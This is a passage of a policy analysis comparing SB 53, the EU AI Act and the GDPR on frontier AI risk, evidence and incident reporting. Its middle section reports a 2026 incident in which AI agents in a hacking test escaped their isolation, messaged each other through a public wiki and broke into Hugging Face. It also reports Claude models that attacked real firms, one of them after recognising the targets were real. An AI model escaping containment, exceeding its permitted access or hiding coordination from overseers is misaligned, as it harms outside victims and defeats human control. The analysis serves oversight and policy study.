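Large developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. The developer must explain how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also address the dangers of using its models inside the company, including the danger that a model gets around staff oversight. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of these internal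 dangers to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

The law lets developers decide what these policies contain. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with a weak policy can therefore comply by describing the policy honestly and following it. But it breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

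SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the whistleblower monthly updates.

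Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed the group. An engineer in another team who sees a colleague alter a safety test might not qualify. SB 53 does leave California's general whistleblower law in place, which gives other employees some protection when they report violations.

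Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that cap is 0.01% of revenue, while the AI Act's 3% ceiling would allow a fine of $300 million. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trains a powerful model with investors' money has to publish a transparency report but faces no penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't.

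### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
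- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Fifty-one serious injuries are enough to meet the first threshold, though news reports often shorten it to 50 deaths. If a model acting alone shut down a hospital's computers and 51 patients were seriously hurt, that would count. Ten separate attacks that each injured ten people would not, even though they hurt almost twice as many. A fall in share prices would not count either, because the statute excludes lost equity value from property damage.

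On a plain reading, the definition's part on cyberattacks does not cover a criminal gang that uses a model to cause $2 billion of damage while closely supervising it, because the model has human oversight. The definition also excludes risks from information already available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. Developers therefore do not have to treat a textbook answer as a catastrophic risk, but someone has to judge how much a model adds by collecting and explaining information scattered across many sources.

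The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It extends to fundamental rights and society as a whole, and it contains no numerical thresholds. The Code of Practice names four risks that developers must always assess.

| | SB 53 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Expert-level help | Named in the Code |
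| Cyberattacks | Those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Named in the Code, including help to human attackers |
| Loss of control | Model evades its developer or user | Named in the Code |
| Large-scale manipulation | Not covered | Named in the Code |
| Fundamental rights | Not covered | Part of the Act's definition |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | None |

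California's definition is easier to apply after a disaster, because officials can count the injured, but beforehand it is nearly as vague as the European one. SB 53 sets no minimum probability for a harm to count as "material", so a developer that estimates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such a harm has to decide for itself whether that qualifies.

### What a quiet record can show

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 every year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through ten in a row is

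*0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.*

There would be a 90% probability of seeing nothing at all in a decade, although the danger was real throughout.

The same calculation can run backwards. To find which yearly chances ten quiet years rule out at 95% confidence, one looks for the chance *p* at which such a decade would have a probability of only 5%:

*(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.26.*

A decade without a catastrophe rules out only a yearly chance above about 26%. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1% would take almost 300 catastrophe-free years.

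Ten years without a catastrophe are still some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who initially thought yearly chances of 1% and 10% equally plausible should afterwards put about 72% on the lower figure, because a decade without a catastrophe is 2.6 times as likely if the yearly chance is 1%. But this assumes that the chance stays the same each year. AI models change so much that a safe year with weak models is little evidence of what will happen the next year with stronger ones.

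Near misses are more frequent than catastrophes, so they might provide a better record. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the company admitted that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of 80 such events became a catastrophe, the same formula still allows a chance of up to about 3.7% that any one of them would. At 3.7%, another 80 events would have a 95% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. This calculation simplifies by treating the events as equal trials, although they differed in severity. Near misses are more useful for finding out how safeguards fail than for estimating how often people will die.

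### Tests and trials

The simplest substitute for a record of harm is a test of what a model knows. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 and long since overtaken by newer models, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

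This is strong evidence that the model could answer difficult laboratory questions, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could use it to do the laboratory work. That also requires equipment, materials, manual skill and the ability to recognise which of the model's answers are wrong.

Researchers can test this more directly with an uplift trial. They randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model and compare how well the two groups do. Randomisation matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined.

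Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic's system card for the model reports average scores of 63% for participants with Claude and 25% for those with only the internet. The trial did not test whether the plans would work in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 beginners attempted tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

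The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter if many people tried, or show what stronger models would do.

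### From a capability to a probability

Even a perfect uplift trial would not establish the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many people want to cause one, how many of them get past the model's safeguards, and how often they would have succeeded without the model.

Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 (these numbers are invented). If 200 people a year make a serious attempt with the model's help, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from about 0.2% to 2%. If only five people try, it rises from 0.005% to 0.05%. The danger is 40 times greater in the first case, even though the model's capability and the measured uplift are the same in both.

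If safeguards stop nine out of ten of the 200 attackers from getting useful help, the yearly chance rises from 0.2% to just under 0.4%, rather than to 2%. A developer can test its safeguards, but it has no practical way to find out by experiment how many people want to commit mass murder.

### Expert forecasts

Forecasters try to estimate the likelihood of the whole chain of events at once. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 experienced forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was mandatory.

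A legislator could use these figures to weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it. An increase of 1.2 percentage points in the chance of at least 100,000 deaths amounts to at least 1,200 extra deaths a year on average, which would justify considerable expense.

But the figures are opinions, and the next few years are unlikely to show which is right. The probability of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% if the yearly chance is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. The experts also underestimated AI's abilities, which researchers could test. Most expected AI to need until after 2030 to match the team of virologists, but o3 had done so by April 2025. This suggests that they were picturing weaker models than the ones that existed when they gave their baseline estimate of 0.3%, though it doesn't show that they were wrong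 about epidemics too.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a developer's written argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a specified use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes borrowing the method from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that fixed design rules did not make companies think about everything that could go wrong. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

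Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a chatbot open to anyone with an online account. The case aims to show that the system has a less than 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Its main argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. The developer supports this with test results and reports from outsiders who attacked the model. The developer also defines the argument's scope, including a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

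A framework under SB 53 covers all of a company's frontier models, and the company may choose its own limits. A safety case covers one system and must also justify the limits. If a developer's rule is to release any model that makes beginners less than 50% more successful at a dangerous task, the developer would have to explain in the safety case why 50% is safe and 60% is not.

A safety case for the figure of 1 in 10 million would also depend heavily on judgement. Supporting the figure from the record alone would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. The developer therefore has to build it from estimates about attackers, safeguards and the model's abilities, and a small mistake in one of them could make the result wrong by a factor of a thousand. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be adequate for a real system. They acknowledge that little empirical evidence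 shows safety cases work, although most practitioners in other industries think they do. They also acknowledge that critics say safety cases can create false confidence.

Developers also find it harder to argue that their models are unable to cause harm as the models improve. If a model outperforms most virologists on laboratory questions, its developer has to argue instead that the safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to establish this reliably for much more capable systems.

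### Whether the law should wait for evidence

Sceptics think legislators should understand a danger before they regulate it. Governor Gavin Newsom took a similar view when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he asked for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Mario Draghi also prefers rules based on demonstrated risks. A rule written too early may require the wrong test or guard against the wrong danger, and it can be hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around it.

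The usual reply is that waiting is risky when the harm is irreversible. Suppose a rule costs developers $200 million a year and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The rule is worth having if the yearly chance without it is 1%, because it then prevents $500 million of damage a year on average, but not if the chance is 0.1%, because it then prevents only $50 million.

Waiting ten years would probably leave legislators almost as unsure which figure is right, because a decade without a disaster has a probability of 90% under the higher figure and 99% under the lower. If the higher figure was correct, they would also have accepted a 10% chance of the disaster by waiting.

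This reply is convincing against anyone who wants to wait for an actual catastrophe, but it can justify too much. If the imagined disaster costs $100 trillion instead of $100 billion, a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is enough to make the same rule worthwhile, and nobody can show that the chance is lower. Tests and trials partly guard against such arguments by giving legislators a reason to worry about some dangers more than others. Many sceptics could also accept this kind of indirect evidence, and the disagreement would then be over how much of it a law needs.

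SB 53 is an attempt at a compromise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts whom Newsom convened after his veto, recommended a "trust but verify" approach that lets developers choose their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and tightens the rules later if the evidence is bad. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out such laws, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench ineffective policies and acting late can leave people exposed. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce information for better laws.

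Disclosure is much less burdensome than a ban or a licence, so a sceptic has less to lose by accepting it. But the information is useful only if it is true, and SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute's text supports this criticism, because it does not give California the power to test a model itself, which the EU's AI Office has.

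The public also cannot see much of the evidence. Reports of critical incidents, assessments of internal use and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the public will get yearly summaries with companies' names removed. There are good security reasons for some of this secrecy, but it limits how much outside researchers can learn.

### The first year of SB 53

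Singer and colleagues published their study in November 2026, just over a year after Newsom signed SB 53. They describe risks that were hypothetical when the law passed as "serious, documented concerns", because models have since found unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. They call the law a critical first step and say that California needs better evaluators, fuller information on serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own development. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and one of the advisers has since joined OpenAI.

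The first public accusation under the law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that under the framework this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied any breach, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

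OpenAI conceded that its framework's wording was ambiguous, though Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought it was perfectly clear. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Whether the company broke the law therefore depended on the meaning of a sentence it had written itself and on a capability it could not measure directly. OpenAI had explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model, which helps its case, but the explanation would have been more credible if it had come before the company needed it.

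The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and follow it honestly.

California's most serious action against a frontier developer relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The suit followed a September subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

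The accusations still closely resemble breaches of SB 53. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored its own internal policies. The state may have chosen the older laws because it wants a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, while SB 53 provides only for a penalty. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

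The suit also bears on whether developers will supply the evidence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the allegations are true, even a formal investigation did not produce the information that disclosure was supposed to provide.

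State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it a mistake that the law had not covered the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California had started to strengthen its oversight before the suit. In September Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry should not "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

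On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and gave a group of experts two months to propose more. The options included placing independent verifiers inside developers' offices and requiring an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

The resulting recommendations go well beyond disclosure. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California two days after the suit, proposes that the state set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and release. The state would also gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

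Newsom's position has changed considerably since his 2024 veto, when he asked for more empirical analysis first. The new evidence consists of escapes and intrusions, which are more convincing proof than any test score that safeguards fail, but it still doesn't establish the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Even so, the proposals would move some of the hardest judgements from developers to the state. Officials who set a baseline standard must decide how much risk is acceptable, and those who can order a shutdown may have only hours to decide whether a danger is real.

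## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the rules for reporting incidents

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. Legislators had this kind of loss of control in mind when they wrote frontier AI laws. But it is doubtful how far the EU's reporting rule covers the main model involved, and California's rule probably doesn't cover the event.

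### The intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran on isolated machines with no direct internet access. OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it builds into its products because it wanted to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution.

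Agents that were stuck found flaws in OpenAI's own systems that let them exchange messages and reach the internet, where they looked for the answers. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The attack didn't improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly concluded that the test also checked how they had found it.

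Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent had broken in, but the company did not yet know whose agent it was. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, and it made its role public two days later. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. The test had no monitoring of the kind OpenAI now uses, which the company says would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

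The news prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet access. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that provided the test environment, Claude did have internet access, and it mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

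The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it early on but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That is reasonable for the open connection, though it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7's behavior. OpenAI's case is much harder to explain this way, because its agents had to break through their isolation before they could reach anyone.

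### The harm

Nobody is known to have been hurt. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform or with the software it publishes. According to the company's later timeline, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym. Hugging Face still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists.

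OpenAI's own customers lost no data. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used exposed credentials during the attack to enter four accounts on four other online services.

One of Anthropic's incidents may have been worse for the victim. Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company.

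### Three duties to report

The GDPR, the AI Act and SB 53 each contain a duty to report that could apply to such an event.

| | GDPR | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model |
| Who reports | The controller of the data | The model's developer | The model's developer |
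| To whom | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under the GDPR, the duty to report would have fallen on Hugging Face, the company whose data the agents reached, not OpenAI. Whether the duty applied depends largely on what some technical records contained. According to a passage reproduced on skybrian, a blog that quotes the same timeline as Schneier, the only customer records the agents read were operational metadata about search queries. If these included usernames or IP addresses, they were personal data, though the risk to people from a few search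 records could well be too low to require notice. Hugging Face would have had to document the breach internally in either case.

Hugging Face's announcement mentions a report to law enforcement but none to a data protection authority. Because the company was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data, this is weak evidence that it saw no need to notify one.

The 72 hours begin when the controller becomes aware of a breach, which can be long after it happened. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them on 27 July. If the GDPR applied to them and the stolen data included personal data, their deadline was 30 July, although the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April.

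**The AI Act.** Here the developer must report, so the duty would have fallen on OpenAI. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and
- serious harm to property or the environment.

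DLA Piper's lawyers point out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. An attack that forces a company to rebuild its servers might count as serious harm to property, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, is clearer. It names serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives the developer five days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers may report similar incidents together if they meet the earliest deadline, and that they must keep their records for at least five years.

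On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so the Code gave it until 25 July to report the intrusion. It met that deadline if the early Commission briefing described by The Indian Express counts as a report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* confirms that the company reported the intrusion to the AI Office.

But OpenAI apparently did not report two other events. Independent researchers found that more than 3,000 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had made 14,666 edits to a German wiki for software developers between 11 May and 2 July, using it as a message board. Other researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried in May to exploit a security flaw in RubyGems, a public software registry. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt.

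Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said on 7 September, while discussing the wiki, that an incident report from OpenAI had arrived. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Euractiv's account is more specific and probably right, since the spokesperson may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI interprets "serious" rather narrowly.

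A narrow reading is easy to defend because the Act's definition requires harm that has already happened. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* describes this as odd for a law that is otherwise about risk. The GDPR is stricter on this point. A hospital that leaves a laptop full of patient records on a train may have to report it within 72 hours, even if nobody opens the files.

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them count only if they cause death or injury: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and loss of control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion was none of these three.

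The fourth kind of incident requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes tests designed to provoke this behaviour. ExploitGym was meant to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a flaw in a barrier isn't obviously the same as deceiving the people who built it. Scott Wiener, the law's author, thinks the intrusion didn't qualify. If it did, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it to the state.

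OpenAI told the public within two days of the alert, much faster than the AI rules would have required, so longer or shorter deadlines would have made little difference. The larger delay was the roughly a week that its agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems before the alert. All three deadlines depend on when a company learns of an event, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. None of the three laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, when the agents had not yet done any known harm to outsiders.

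### Models that never go on sale

Another gap in the AI Act concerns the internal research model behind most of the attack. Anselm Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank cep, that the intrusion probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

The Act's definitions support the same conclusion. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, examines three of them. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU. Under the chapter on general-purpose models, a developer that keeps a model in its laboratory would therefore have no duty to test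 it, secure it or report incidents involving it.

The exemption makes sense for most products. A prototype car on a closed track can't run over a pedestrian, so regulators can wait until the manufacturer wants to sell it. The exemption is much less suitable for an AI model that can break out of its test environment.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that lawyers are unsure how this applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. An escape is a poor fit for real-world testing, because the Act describes such testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data. The term would suit a case like the one in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

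OpenAI's duty to report the Hugging Face attack is easier to establish through GPT-5.6 Sol than through the research model. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, so its developer had to report serious incidents. OpenAI was testing a special version without the usual safeguards, but it would be strange if a company could escape the duty by removing the safety features from a model it sells. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the attack had involved only the research model, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting it.

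Other lawyers think the Act applies more broadly to unreleased models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because they never release it. The official texts partly support this view. Under the Code of Practice, developers should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells, or in ways that affect people's rights.

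Under the guidelines, an unreleased model could count as placed on the market if its developer uses it every day to run a paid service, even if customers never interact with the model directly. This reading covers much internal use, but it is a poor fit for a research prototype that the company was only testing. The Code's language about a model's whole lifecycle is also most convincing for a model that eventually goes on sale. The counter-reading therefore narrows the gap but does not close it for the model that mattered most here.

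The Commission has not settled the question. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office formally questioned both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission evidently believes it may ask about the incidents, but its requests do not decide which duties applied.

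The GDPR has no comparable gap, because its duties start as soon as a company handles personal data. A bank that copies customers' files into an experimental system has to report a dangerous leak even if it abandons the experiment a month later and customers never hear of the experiment. Europe could therefore regulate the personal data used to train an unreleased model more strictly than what the model does when it escapes.

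California's SB 53 is closer to the GDPR on this point because it defines a frontier model by its training, not its release. The attack fell outside California's rule because the rule requires an injury. In Europe, the difficulty is that the main model was not for sale. A legislature could close both gaps by requiring a report whenever a model gets out of a test environment, even if the model is not for sale and no one is hurt.

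### Evidence about the danger

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke through real barriers and attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, continuing for days without anyone directing them. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot". Sceptics can no longer credibly say that models escape their developers' control only in thought experiments and staged demonstrations.

The central facts of the attack seem unlikely to have been invented. Hugging Face found and announced the intrusion before OpenAI came forward, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. The Digital SME Alliance notes, however, that almost everything known about the attack comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, and accepts that the company's disclosure may have been partly a marketing exercise.

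The law firm Lowenstein concludes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures show the risk is no longer hypothetical but do not establish a pattern across the industry.

These incidents are even weaker evidence about the odds of a catastrophe. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but this rate depends on how many of its test environments were misconfigured and how many of its tasks involved hacking. The rate might have been zero if every connection had been properly closed. Nobody can convert it into a yearly probability of a catastrophe, because no run came close to one and a single contained intrusion is too little evidence for an estimate.

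The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had asked its models to hack and had removed the safeguards its customers' versions have. It later measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the settings used in ChatGPT can cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Some agents also refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing. These facts make a similar attack by an ordinary chatbot less likely, but they are less reassuring about future tests, because developers will keep removing safeguards to find out what stronger models can do.

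### Undoing the damage

Once strangers have copied a leaked file, nobody can make them all delete it, but people can often limit the consequences. Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, which made them useless to anyone who still had a copy. A person can change a leaked phone number with some trouble, but not a leaked diagnosis. The harm also depends on what people do with the stolen file.

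OpenAI's research model was easier to withdraw than a leaked file because it ran on OpenAI's own computers. The company stopped the tests, then deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. Hugging Face could clean its systems without worrying that the same agents would return.

That was possible only because OpenAI still controlled the model's weights. If agents had copied the weights to computers elsewhere, nobody could have recalled the copies and each copy could have kept acting, which would have combined the problems of both cases. Neither company has reported such copying, and Anthropic states that its models did not copy themselves out. But OpenAI's agents did gain full control of one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

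An escaped frontier model would still be easier to find than a stolen list of phone numbers, which fits on any laptop. Running such a model takes expensive, specialised chips, which only a limited number of companies rent out. Escaped models will become harder to find as chips improve and smaller models gain similar abilities.

Withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. The registry removed Mythos 5's software after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it. If a future model disabled a hospital's equipment, a patient could die before anyone shut the model down.

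Compensation and fines are a tolerable remedy for many data leaks, but they would be of little use after a catastrophe. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. The shortest reporting deadline in any of the three laws is 24 hours. A regulator that learns of an escape from such a report can investigate and warn other developers, but it will almost always be too late to stop the escape.

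## The computing threshold for frontier models and the speed of technical change

Most duties to test a model or report an incident apply only to frontier models. Under the AI Act and SB 53, whether a model counts as one depends mainly on its training compute, the number of operations used to train it. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. As developers learn to train more efficiently, models below these thresholds become more capable, so the thresholds cover less of the risk.

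The GDPR has no computing threshold. Its central rules are general principles that apply to both a paper card index and a chatbot, so its supporters can present it as a lasting law. But a principle can also become outdated if nobody can tell what it requires of a new technology.

### Why legislators count operations

A developer can calculate training compute before it starts. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly

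*6 × parameters × tokens,*

where parameters are the numbers the model learns and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses it. A test of dangerous abilities, by contrast, gives no answer until the model exists. Computing power is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out small firms without anyone having to examine their models.

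The American threshold came first, in President Biden's 2023 executive order. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the order's reporting duties covered only systems more advanced than any that existed at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California kept the threshold. The EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, which was low enough to include GPT-4 by most outside estimates.

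The EU's threshold only creates a presumption, so the Commission can exempt models above it and include models below it. California's threshold is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is.

### How a fixed number ages

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If a capability takes *C₀* operations today, then after *t* years it takes

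*C₀ ÷ 6ᵗ.*

| Years later | Capability that first took 10^25 | Capability that first took 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
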